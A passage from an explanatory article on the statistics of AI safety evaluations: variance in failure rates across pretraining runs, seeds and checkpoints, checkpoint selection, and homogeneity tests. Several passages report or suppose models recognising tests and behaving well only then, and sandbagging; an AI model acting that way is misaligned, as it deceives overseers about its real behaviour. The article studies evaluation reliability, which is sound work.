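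The text collection matters more for the overall failure rate than for the profile. Chang and colleagues split the variance of the overall rate into a part for the recipe, a part for the pretraining run within the recipe, and a part for the post-training seed:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Share of variance (95% interval) | Share with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
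| Recipe (text collection) | 3.5 | 49% (12% to 70%) | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 32% (16% to 59%) | 49% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 19% (11% to 37%) | 28% |

The standard deviations and the second judge's shares use the judges' own labels, while the shares in the middle column include a correction for the main judge's errors. The intervals are wide, and whether the recipe or the pretraining run has the larger share depends on the judge, so it would be wrong to quote 49% as a stable property of language models. With either judge, the two kinds of run-to-run variation together account for a large part of the differences between models, about half with one and three quarters with the other.

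With these standard deviations one can calculate how far the average of a few models is likely to be from the average of their recipe. If a researcher has $n_B$ pretraining runs and post-trains each of them $n_P$ times, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation for the pretraining run and $\sigma_P$ the one for the post-training seed. A single model has a standard error of 3.44 points. One model from each of three pretraining runs reduces it to 1.99. Post-training a single base model four times is less useful, with a standard error of 2.93, because all four models share whatever was unusual about that base.

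Collecting more responses from the same model would hardly help. Each model gave about 64,000 responses. Treating them as independent draws from the recipe would give a standard error of about 0.2 points, roughly 17 times too small.

If the models in the invented example varied like these, its five runs from one base model would show a little over a third of the run-to-run variance. Measuring the rest would require repeating the pretraining.

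An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the typical difference between recipes, so comparisons based on one model per recipe gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. This rate ranged from 45% for the closest pairs of recipes to under 1% for those farthest apart. It was 14.8% among pairs whose averages differed by at least two points.

### The same seed can give a different run

All of these comparisons between pretraining runs also changed the pretraining seed. The two same-seed repeats of one base model, mentioned earlier, separate the effect of rerunning the training from the effect of changing the seed. They used the same data in the same order, so only the hardware, the software versions and the order in which the processors added numbers could differ.

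In short test runs with the same seed, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of full training, each repeat's weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. After post-training, models from the three same-seed runs had an average corrected correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 on this text collection for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a pretraining run did.

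The seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, and the researchers also tested sharing only one of them. Models whose base runs shared only the initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models whose base runs shared only the data order. Models whose base runs shared neither correlated at 0.823.

Two pretraining runs with the same seed should therefore count as two repetitions, although they may be slightly more alike than runs with different seeds. Recording the seed also isn't enough to preserve a model, because a developer who deletes the weights and trains again with the same seed will probably get a model with noticeably different weak points.

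This doesn't carry over to post-training. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how they split the work across processors. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999, and their refusal rates differed by at most 2.2 points on any of the seven sources of prompts. Post-training starts from a finished model and is much shorter, so small rounding differences probably have less chance to grow. A developer who repeats post-training with an old seed may get a near copy of the earlier model, and counting it as a new run would make the recipe look more consistent than it is.

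### How far the results reach

Chang and colleagues' models all come from one family and had nearly the same post-training. Among smaller models in the family, the disagreement between runs showed no sign of disappearing with size. The correlation between runs of the main recipe was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. But commercial models can be hundreds of times larger, and nobody has published a similar experiment on them, since it would require repeating their pretraining several times.

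The results also depend on keeping the safety data fixed. When the researchers replaced the safety examples used in the first stage of post-training, the profiles of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558, which is lower than the correlation between different runs with the same safety data. The pretraining run strongly affects the profile, but changing the safety data can affect it even more. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the two main prompt sources, and the removed examples included training data from that source.

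A third problem is that the judge missed almost no real failures but counted many refusals as compliance. This inflated the average failure rate and probably the figures in percentage points too. If those figures shrink in the same proportion as the average did after correction, the 3.44 points for a single model become about 1.8.

Judge errors could also distort the correlations. Two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. Two authors checked this by labelling 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. With the human labels, models that shared a run still correlated more strongly than models that did not, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. The judge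 may exaggerate the effect somewhat, but it is unlikely to have created it.

### Fine-tuning seeds and sampling seeds

Many developers only fine-tune models that others have released. For them, the relevant evidence comes from Fraser and colleagues, who fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data with five seeds each. They tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share that the model carried out.

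Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, so a single run would have been enough to show this. The size of the effect varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model carried out 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another. More passes either raised the harmfulness score or left it elevated, so two studies that stop at different points can also get different scores from the same recipe.

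Smaller effects could disappear in a single run. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded the opposite.

The gap between 73% and 82% comes from tests at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling of responses adds to the differences between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how much a fixed model's responses vary. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and repeated the test with five sampling seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

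At a temperature of 1, an average of 19.4% of requests received different labels under different seeds. At a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely continuation, the figure was 7.8%. The judge caused some of these differences. For 154 requests, one model gave identical responses under all five seeds, but the judge still labelled the responses to 9 of them differently.

A researcher who takes one response per request from each of two training runs will therefore see disagreements even if the two models are identical. This is why Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses and corrected for the remaining noise.

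Most of these changes cancel out in the overall failure rate, because some requests flip from safe to unsafe and others flip the other way. In Chang and colleagues' data, sampling noise in the overall rate had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. With one response per prompt it would have been about 0.7 points, still well below the 2.7 points for the pretraining run and the 2.1 for the post-training seed. Trying several sampling seeds on one model gives a useful error bar for that model, but it is almost no help in predicting how the next training run will turn out.

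### Two comparisons from outside safety

Differences between runs are easier to measure in image generation, because researchers can do more runs. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 image generators with one recipe and scored each ten times with different sampling seeds. They used FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. The average was 34.74, and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.44, about 3.2 times the standard deviation between repeated tests of one generator.

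The spread between runs was about 1.3% of the average score, and it stayed between 1% and 2% for larger generators and longer training. This is a reason not to assume that scale will remove the variation, though it doesn't prove that large language models vary as much as small ones.

Dufour and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness one at a time. The noise that this kind of training adds at every step produced 77% of the full standard deviation by itself, the initial weights 67%, and the data order 51%. If the three sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The actual value is 0.44, so their effects partly overlap. Changing any one source noticeably moved the score, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable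 difference.

However, the two studies seem to disagree about repeating a seed. When Dufour and colleagues repeated one seed 24 times, the generators' FID scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047, less than the noise from sampling images. One likely reason is that the image generators stayed much closer together. Their weights typically differed by 5% or 6% of their overall size, while those of the repeated language models differed by more than 100%. The studies also used different measurements. FID is a single score for a whole set of images, so it can hide differences between generators, just as two language models with different profiles can have the same overall failure rate. A developer who wants to know whether a repeated seed gives a new run will have to compare the finished models' profiles as well as their averages.

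The other comparison is closer to everyday practice. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing data sets and training schedules before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had been trying to explain.

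But all three models wrote essentially all of their reasoning in Greek, as they were trained to do. Runs that agree on one safety score may therefore differ on another.

### How much of the spread comes from a finite test?

There is a good argument that many of these differences are less serious than they look. Suppose that every run of a recipe gives one response to each of $n$ prompts, and that a share $q_i$ of the runs fails on prompt $i$. Suppose also that a run's luck on one prompt has nothing to do with its luck on another. The variance of the observed failure rate between runs is then

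$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)\;\le\;\frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{n}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_i$. This variance shrinks toward zero as the test gets longer. On an unlimited supply of similar prompts, all runs would have the same failure rate, so they would be homogeneous even though their scores differ on any particular test.

Keller Jordan found in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2024) that repeated training runs of image classifiers had clearly different accuracies on standard test sets but would differ very little on the wider population of images from which those sets came. Picking the run with the best test score would then mostly mean picking the run that was lucky on those particular images.

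The argument may well explain a good part of the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found, between 73% and 82%. With 440 instructions and a rate of about 77%, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points. At that maximum, five runs would span 4.6 points on average, and 9 points or more about once in a hundred times. The gap is the widest of 40 ranges, one for each combination of model, data set, number of passes and temperature, so its size wouldn't be very surprising. But real instructions differ in difficulty, which makes the standard deviation smaller than the maximum used here. We can't tell from these data whether those two models would differ by nine points or by two on a much longer test.

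Chang and colleagues' overall rates are harder to explain this way. One can estimate from their figures that a pretraining run typically shifts the failure rate on a single prompt by about 14 points. If these shifts were independent, they would nearly cancel over 3,212 prompts, and the overall rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The actual standard deviation for the pretraining run was 2.7 points, more than ten times as large. The shifts aren't fully independent, because many of the prompts resemble each other, but chance would produce 2.7 points only if the 3,212 prompts were equivalent to fewer than 30 independent ones. More plausibly, some pretraining runs lead to models that refuse less often in general.

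The disagreement between profiles is different, because the argument starts from the premise that runs fail on different prompts and concludes that this needn't affect their average. Chang and colleagues could have found a correlation of 0.811 even if all the runs had the same failure rate. In that case, the disagreement would matter to someone looking for a model's weak points but not to someone who only needs the average.

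The Greek models violate the assumption that luck is independent across questions. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, while the other two did so in 10% and 3%. Such a fault affects every kind of question at once. In another retraining with a new seed, the share of true statements that a model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes of statement did not change. A longer test with the same mix of questions would not average out such failures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the error from their choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and judged the variation from training to be about twice as large.

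In the invented example, each run's score comes from 400 requests. If all five runs had a true failure rate of 3.75%, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Chance variation in the requests is therefore enough to explain the differences between runs 1, 2, 3 and 5, whose scores range from 2% to 3.75%. Run 4's score of 7.5% is much harder to explain this way.

### Do runs fall into two groups?

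A standard deviation describes runs well if their scores cluster around the average, but not if most runs turn out fine and a few go wrong, as in the invented recipe whose runs fail on either 1% or 11% of requests. The second case would be more worrying for safety, because the average looks acceptable and a developer with two or three runs may never see a bad one.

The evidence that real recipes behave like this is suggestive but thin. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their three scores as evidence of an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter, and estimate that roughly one run in three scores about eight points low. The collapse in answer format in the low-scoring run supports the idea that something specific went wrong. However, with one bad run out of three, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of bad runs is about 1% to 91%, which rules out very little.

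Aggarwal's six runs of his main recipe for declining unanswerable questions show a similar gap on cryptocurrency, where two runs scored far below the other four. But with so few questions and runs, a gap this large can easily appear by chance.

Dufour and colleagues had more runs and found a clearer pattern when they varied only the data order. Most of those generators scored nearly the same, but a few scored distinctly worse, and the researchers compare these to training failures. When they varied only the initial weights, the scores were spread roughly symmetrically. The data-order scores have a long tail on one side, which is not quite the same as two separate groups but causes the same problem for a developer who trains only a few times.

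Chang and colleagues' study shows little sign of runs that went badly wrong. All 300 pairs of models from different runs of the same recipe had corrected correlations between 0.716 and 0.857, and a model that had lost most of its refusals would probably have stood out. But the study had only three pretraining runs per recipe, which is too few to find a rare failure in any one recipe. If one in five runs of a recipe goes wrong, a developer needs 14 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

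## Can checkpoints of one run count as repeated measurements?

Training five runs is expensive, but a developer who has trained only one may already have twenty of its checkpoints saved. Scores from those checkpoints are repeated measurements of how one run behaved late in its training, and they can't replace scores from twenty runs of the recipe. The checkpoints aren't exchangeable with one another either, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, behaviour can drift as training continues, and developers often choose which checkpoint to release after seeing the scores.

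### Why twenty checkpoints may be worth two or three

In an exchangeable set, every pair of results must be equally correlated, because relabelling can turn any pair into any other. The final checkpoints of separate runs can meet this condition. Checkpoints of one run usually can't, because each is the previous checkpoint plus a little more training, so checkpoints 1 and 2 resemble each other more than checkpoints 1 and 20 do. This is true even if the run's failure rate is neither rising nor falling overall.

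To see how much information the neighbours share, add a term to the earlier formula for a run's failure rate:

$$\theta_{rt}=\mu+b_r+u_{rt}$$

As before, $\mu$ is the recipe's average and $b_r$ is the run's own deviation from it. The new term $u_{rt}$ is checkpoint $t$'s deviation from the run's own level. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. In the simplest model, first-order autocorrelation, each $u_{rt}$ is a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous one plus fresh noise, and checkpoints $k$ places apart have a correlation of $\varphi^k$. With $\varphi=0.8$, neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, and the first and last of twenty have a correlation of about 0.01.

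If the wobble has standard deviation $\sigma_u$, the variance of its average over $n$ checkpoints is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\varphi^k\right]$$

For independent checkpoints, the bracket equals 1. For a long correlated series, it approaches $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$. Dividing $n$ by that value gives the effective number of independent checkpoints:

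$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n(1-\varphi)}{1+\varphi}$$

With $\varphi=0.8$, the short formula counts 20 checkpoints as 20 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 2.2, independent measurements. This is slightly too low, as the full bracket gives 2.8. The short formula fails badly for short series. For five checkpoints it gives 0.56, which is impossible because even one checkpoint counts as one measurement. The full bracket gives 1.4.

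Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help much. With forty checkpoints over the same stretch of training, neighbouring checkpoints would be closer together and $\varphi$ would rise to about 0.89, so the short formula would again give an effective sample size of 2.2. Keeping only every fourth of the original twenty checkpoints would still give 2.1, with a quarter of the testing.

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the real value is hard to estimate from test scores because sampling noise hides it. Suppose the wobble in the true failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each checkpoint is tested on 400 fresh requests, which adds sampling noise of about 0.95 points at a failure rate of 3.75%. The scores of neighbouring checkpoints would then correlate at only about 0.17, even if their true failure rates correlate at 0.8. A low correlation between scores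 therefore doesn't show that the checkpoints are independent.

Averaging the twenty scores still helps if the aim is to learn about this run. Fresh requests at each checkpoint make the sampling noise independent, so averaging reduces it. In this example, the standard error for the run's own level falls from 1.07 points with one checkpoint to 0.36 with twenty. Treating all the scores as independent would give 0.24, which is too small. If every checkpoint gets the same 400 requests, all the scores share the error from that choice of requests, and averaging doesn't remove it.

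Adding checkpoints from the same run barely improves the precision of a claim about the recipe, because $b_r$ is the same at every checkpoint. Suppose runs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, a little less than Chang and colleagues found for single models. The standard error for the recipe's average is then 3.2 points with one checkpoint of one run, 3.0 with twenty checkpoints of that run, and 1.4 with one checkpoint from each of five runs.

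Suppose the developer in the invented example had trained only run 4 and tested twenty late checkpoints, with 400 requests each and a failure rate of 7.5% throughout. Pooling gives 600 unsafe responses in 8,000, and a standard 95% interval of 6.9% to 8.1%. That interval may fairly describe run 4 late in training. But the five runs together averaged 3.75%, and the developer could not have learned from the 8,000 responses that run 4 was unusual.

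### Late checkpoints as a gauge of noise

Late checkpoints may still help a developer judge how noisy a test is. The best evidence for this comes from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study of which benchmarks give reliable results when researchers compare small language models. They trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order, each with about one billion weights. They also tested about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints of these models. From the results they computed four measures of noise for each benchmark:

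| Measure of noise | What it measures | R² with late-checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Spread between runs with different initial weights | 0.82 |
| Data order | Spread between runs with different data orders | 0.86 |
| Whole-run variation | Average jump from one checkpoint to the next over a full run, minus the overall improvement | 0.95 |
| Late checkpoints | Spread between the last checkpoints of one run | – |

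For the two measures that compare runs, the researchers averaged the scores of each run's last checkpoints before computing the spread. They then divided the spread by the average score to compare benchmarks with different scales.

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Each data point here is a benchmark, so an R² of 0.82 means that if a benchmark's scores vary a lot between late checkpoints, they also tend to vary a lot between runs with different initial weights. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending to a short text, the scores of a small open model's last 30 checkpoints varied by about 0.5% of their average. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they varied by 2.1%. A researcher with a single run can therefore learn that small differences on ARC Challenge deserve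 less trust than on HellaSwag.

Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a shorter account of the study, gives cost as the reason for choosing the late-checkpoint measure. The measure uses checkpoints the developer has already saved, whereas measuring the spread between seeds requires more training runs.

R² can be high even when the two kinds of spread differ in size. If different seeds produced exactly three times as much spread as late checkpoints on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but an error bar for the recipe based on checkpoint spread would be only a third of the right size. Checkpoint spread also doesn't show whether this run came out better or worse than the recipe's average. Twenty late checkpoints can indicate that seeds probably matter on a test, but they can't replace runs with other seeds.

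Part of the relationship may also arise because benchmarks with few questions give noisy scores across both checkpoints and seeds, and because dividing by the average score makes benchmarks with very low scores look noisy on every measure. But test size can't explain all of it. A set of about 30,000 automatically generated questions had more checkpoint noise than a random subset of 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions.

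The spread between a few late checkpoints can even understate the checkpoint noise itself, because neighbouring checkpoints have correlated scores. With $\varphi=0.8$, the standard deviation of five consecutive scores is typically about 0.6 of the true $\sigma_u$. Heineman and colleagues treat the scores as independent when they calculate how many checkpoints to use, so if the scores are correlated, the checkpoints would have to cover a longer stretch of training than their calculation suggests.

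The study's benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, not safety, and its models had not been through post-training. Refusals might follow the same pattern, but the study did not test this. A researcher could do so by repeating one safety training recipe with several seeds, saving late checkpoints of each run, and comparing the spread across seeds with the spread across checkpoints on several safety tests.

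### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training sets would produce the better large model, judged by average score over 30 tasks. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. The researchers note that this removes only one of many sources of noise.

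Another method averages the weights themselves. *MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) merges the most recent checkpoints of a run into one model and tests that model. The paper argues that merging $N$ neighbouring checkpoints divides the variance of their noise by $N$ if that noise is approximately independent. With the autocorrelation of the earlier example, merging five checkpoints would divide the variance by only 1.4.

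Merging made the curves of benchmark scores visibly smoother, partly because successive merged models overlap. If a researcher merges the last five checkpoints each time the run saves a new one, two successive merged models share four of their five checkpoints, so their scores are bound to be closer than those of successive original checkpoints.

Merging also complicates a safety claim, because the merged weights are a new model whose failure rate can differ from the average failure rate of the original models. A score for the merged model is direct evidence about the released model only if the developer releases the merged weights.

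### Drift during training

Training is supposed to change the model, so checkpoint scores can trend as well as fluctuate. Wang and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely the scores followed the order of training. This statistic compares every pair of checkpoints, and it is 1 if the later one always scores higher and averages 0 if the order makes no difference. For their largest model, the unmerged checkpoints had a $\tau$ of 0.86 on a test of school arithmetic and 0.38 on one of two programming tests. Checkpoint order predicted much of the ranking on the arithmetic test, so the checkpoints were far from exchangeable.

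Scores on ability tests usually rise during training, but safety scores can also get worse, as they did in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a failure rate that falls during training could partly reflect better detection of tests.

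Suppose this rise had been steady and a tester had pooled twenty evenly spaced checkpoints. The pooled rate would be 11.3%, which is about half the rate at the end of training and describes the model as it was halfway through. The checkpoints would also have a standard deviation of 5.8 points even if the rise involved no randomness. A developer who wants to use checkpoints to gauge noise therefore has to choose a stretch without much drift or subtract the trend first. A formal test can help decide whether there is a trend.

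Drift can also be sudden. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards that depended only on chance. Some of the models still became much better at arithmetic. Two of the runs started from the same checkpoint, which scored 20.5%. One went from 18.5% correct answers at step 400 to 86.5% at step 500. The other reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%. The training was unusual and the test didn't measure safety, but the results show that neighbouring checkpoints don't always behave alike. A developer who tests a model and then trains it for another hundred steps can't assume that the score still applies.

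Equal scores also don't make two checkpoints equivalent. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, that each answered 3.5% of arithmetic problems correctly. After the same further training, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Similarly, two checkpoints with the same safety failure rate could respond very differently when a customer fine-tunes them.

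### Eight seeds are still eight seeds

In their main experiment, Mao and colleagues took 37 checkpoints from successive points in OLMo-2's training and trained each one further with eight different seeds, again using random rewards, for a total of 296 runs. They counted a run as a success if it gained more than ten percentage points in arithmetic.

Twelve of the checkpoints came from mid-training, a late stage in which the developer switches to more carefully selected data. In order, the numbers of successful seeds out of eight were 4, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 2, 4, 2, 3, 2 and 0. The total is 22 successes in 96 runs, or 23%.

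The pooled 23% is the chance of success for someone who picks one of these twelve checkpoints at random. It isn't necessarily the chance for each checkpoint, which Mao and colleagues estimate separately. With only eight seeds, these separate estimates are very uncertain. Four successes give a 95% interval of 16% to 84%, and no successes give an interval of 0% to 37%. The intervals overlap, so the counts alone don't prove that the first and third checkpoints differ. But a narrow interval around 23% would hide this uncertainty, because calculating it requires assuming that the checkpoints all have the same chance of success.

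The researchers also tested whether random rewards work better on mid-training checkpoints than on earlier ones. For each seed, they averaged the scores from all the mid-training checkpoints, did the same for the earlier checkpoints, and took the difference. This gave eight differences, one per seed, with an average of 17.3 points. Comparing 96 runs with 200 as if every run were independent would have given a misleadingly small standard error. The p-value was 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight pairs in this kind of test, and it rose to 0.094 after they corrected for making twelve such comparisons.

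In a smaller experiment with five seeds and three checkpoints, they again describe their data as five blocks "rather than fifteen independent observations".

Averaging within each seed first is more practical than using the formula for the effective number of checkpoints, because it doesn't require an estimate of $\varphi$. Each seed contributes a single number, however strongly its results are correlated. Heineman and colleagues similarly averaged each run's last checkpoints before comparing runs. In the invented example, a developer who had tested ten late checkpoints of every run could average the ten scores within each run, then estimate the recipe's spread from the five averages, so that the fifty scores would still count as five runs.

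This suits a claim about the training recipe. For a claim about the released model, which is one particular checkpoint, averaging its score with those of earlier checkpoints is reasonable only if there is little drift between them.

### How developers use snapshots

Developers mostly separate these purposes in their documents. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports the final snapshot by default. But it considers both the release candidate (the version it intends to release) and the trend during training when it makes decisions about risk, such as whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

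Pooling scores across checkpoints hides any trend. Suppose three successive checkpoints complete 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, for an average of 20%. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know that the last checkpoint, the release candidate, completes 30% and that its abilities were still rising when training stopped. If the same scores came in reverse order, the average would not change, but the developer would need to make a different decision.

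As described earlier, Anthropic mixed snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 when it searched for sandbagging, but looking for any sign of a behaviour is a different task from scoring the release candidate. Outside testers may also receive more than one version, as the UK AI Security Institute did with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. They need to state which checkpoint each score belongs to.

### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing its score

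Choosing a checkpoint by its test score has the same effect as choosing the best of five seeds. Suppose a developer tests twenty late checkpoints on 400 fresh requests each and releases the one with the fewest unsafe responses. If all twenty have a true failure rate of 3.75%, each will produce 15 unsafe responses on average. The best of them will typically produce about 8, an apparent failure rate of about 2%. On a new set of requests, its expected failure rate is again 3.75%.

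Real checkpoints may differ in their true failure rates, so the one that scores best is often somewhat better than average. As with seeds, only a fresh test can show how much better, and the developer has to report the result of that test whatever it is.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses a pass mark as a stopping rule, training and testing until a checkpoint passes and then releasing it. Every released model will have passed, so readers of the system card would see a pass whether the training made the model safe or only taught it to do well on these tests.

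How much evidence is left depends on how easily an unsafe model can get through. Suppose a safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes by luck 5% of the time. With a single test planned in advance, a pass is 20 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the developer can try up to twenty times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least once is

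$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

A release is now only 1.6 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Checkpoints that share most of their training don't offer twenty independent chances to pass, so luck alone would weaken the evidence less than this figure suggests. Training can weaken it more, because a developer who responds to each failed test by training on similar cases raises the chance of passing at each later attempt.

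An unsafe model could get through in this way if it has learned to behave well in the tested situations but still fails in others, or if it detects tests and behaves well only during them. More responses to the same tests wouldn't expose either problem.

A developer can reply that testers don't have to use a fixed list of prompts. Red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, change their attacks as the model changes, and it is harder to train a model to pass a test that keeps changing. This improves the process, but the developer still has a stopping rule, which is to stop when the red-teamers can no longer find a serious problem. That would also happen if the model had become good at getting past these particular people.

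Earlier checkpoints can also provide evidence about the final model. A model that behaves deceptively at the end of training was probably less skilled at it earlier, so an earlier checkpoint might have revealed the problem, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. The similarity between checkpoints is an advantage here, because problems in one checkpoint are informative about later ones. This argument is fairly convincing for a weakness that develops gradually. It is less convincing if the model learns to recognise tests before it develops the bad behaviour, or if the change is as sudden as in some of Mao and colleagues' runs. Outsiders can also use the earlier results only if the developer publishes them, including the bad ones.

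The strongest reply is to keep some tests out of the training process and run them once, on the release candidate. A pass is then roughly as strong evidence as it appears to be. If the model fails, the developer will naturally try to fix the problem, and the test will then have influenced the model's training. A developer who intends to keep training after a failure therefore needs another unused test in reserve.

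## How do you test whether runs share one failure rate?

Scores from a finite test differ between runs even when the runs have the same true failure rate. A test of homogeneity compares the spread of the scores with the spread that chance alone would produce. The spread due to chance depends on whether all runs answered the same prompts or each got its own, and on whether each prompt got one response or several.

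### Runs with their own requests

In the invented example, every run got a fresh draw of 400 requests and gave one response to each. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that all five runs have one true failure rate:

$$H_0:\ \theta_1=\theta_2=\cdots=\theta_5$$

Let $x_r$ be the number of unsafe responses from run $r$, $n$ the number of requests per run, $k$ the number of runs and $\hat p$ the pooled rate. Under the null hypothesis, each run should have about $n\hat p=15$ unsafe responses, with a variance of $n\hat p(1-\hat p)=14.4$. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared deviations from 15 and divides by that variance:

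$$X^2=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{(x_r-n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}=\frac{49+9+25+225+0}{14.4}=21.3$$

If the runs share one failure rate, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1=4$ degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 4. The probability of a value above 21.3 is then about 0.0003, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences among these five scores.

The test assumes the verdicts are independent, which is reasonable here because each response answers a different, randomly drawn request. It also needs enough expected failures for the approximation to work. A common rule is at least five per run, and here there are 15.

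The test doesn't identify which run differs, although run 4 contributes 225 of the 308 in the sum of squares. To find out, the developer can compare the runs in pairs. Five runs make ten pairs, and running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. After this correction, run 4 differs significantly from run 1 (p = 0.003), run 3 (0.011) and run 2 (0.035), but not from run 5 (0.15).

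### How far apart are the true rates?

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, since a trivial difference gives a tiny p-value if the test is long enough. The between-run variance $\tau^2$ does measure it. The lecture notes Purdue University's *Overdispersion* start from a binomial count whose underlying rate is itself random. The variance of an observed rate then has two parts, one from the runs and one from the finite test:

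$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_r)\approx\tau^2+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}$$

In the invented data, the five observed rates have a variance of 4.81 squared percentage points. Subtracting the 0.90 due to sampling leaves about 3.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points in the true failure rates. If the result of the subtraction is negative, researchers usually report zero.

Five runs are too few to estimate this spread well. If the true rates follow a roughly normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 6.2 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the seed affects the failure rate but has little idea by how much.

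### When every run answers the same prompts

Most developers send all runs the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for every run. Such differences in difficulty reduce the chance variance of a run's failure count. If $p_i$ is the probability of failure on prompt $i$, the same for every run under the null hypothesis, and $\bar p$ is the average over the $n$ prompts, the variance is $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$ minus $\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$. The ordinary chi-square test omits the subtracted term, so its statistic is too small. This makes the test conservative, meaning that it raises false alarms less often than the nominal 5% but also misses more real differences.

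Suppose runs 1 and 5 were the only two, with 8 and 15 unsafe responses. If they answered separate sets of requests, $X^2$ is 2.2 and the p-value is 0.14. Now suppose they answered the same 400 requests, and run 5 failed on the same 8 as run 1 plus 7 others. The runs differ only on those 7. If both runs were equally likely to fail on each request, which run failed on each of the 7 would be a fair coin toss, and the probability that all 7 fall the same way is $2\times(1/2)^7$, or 0.016. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. For larger samples one can use $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ and $c$ count the requests on which only the first or only the second run failed.

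The same thing happens with real data. Lecture notes by Huang include a 1972 study that paired each of 85 Hodgkin's disease patients with a sibling. Tonsils had been removed in 41 of the patients and 33 of the siblings, and the ordinary chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.28. But only 22 pairs differed, 15 where only the patient had the operation and 7 where only the sibling did. McNemar's statistic for those pairs is 2.9, with a p-value of 0.09.

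For more than two runs, William Cochran's Q test of 1950 does the same job. Let $C_r$ be the number of prompts on which run $r$ failed, $R_i$ the number of runs that failed on prompt $i$, and $N$ the total number of failures:

$$Q=\frac{k(k-1)\sum_r (C_r-N/k)^2}{\sum_i R_i(k-R_i)}$$

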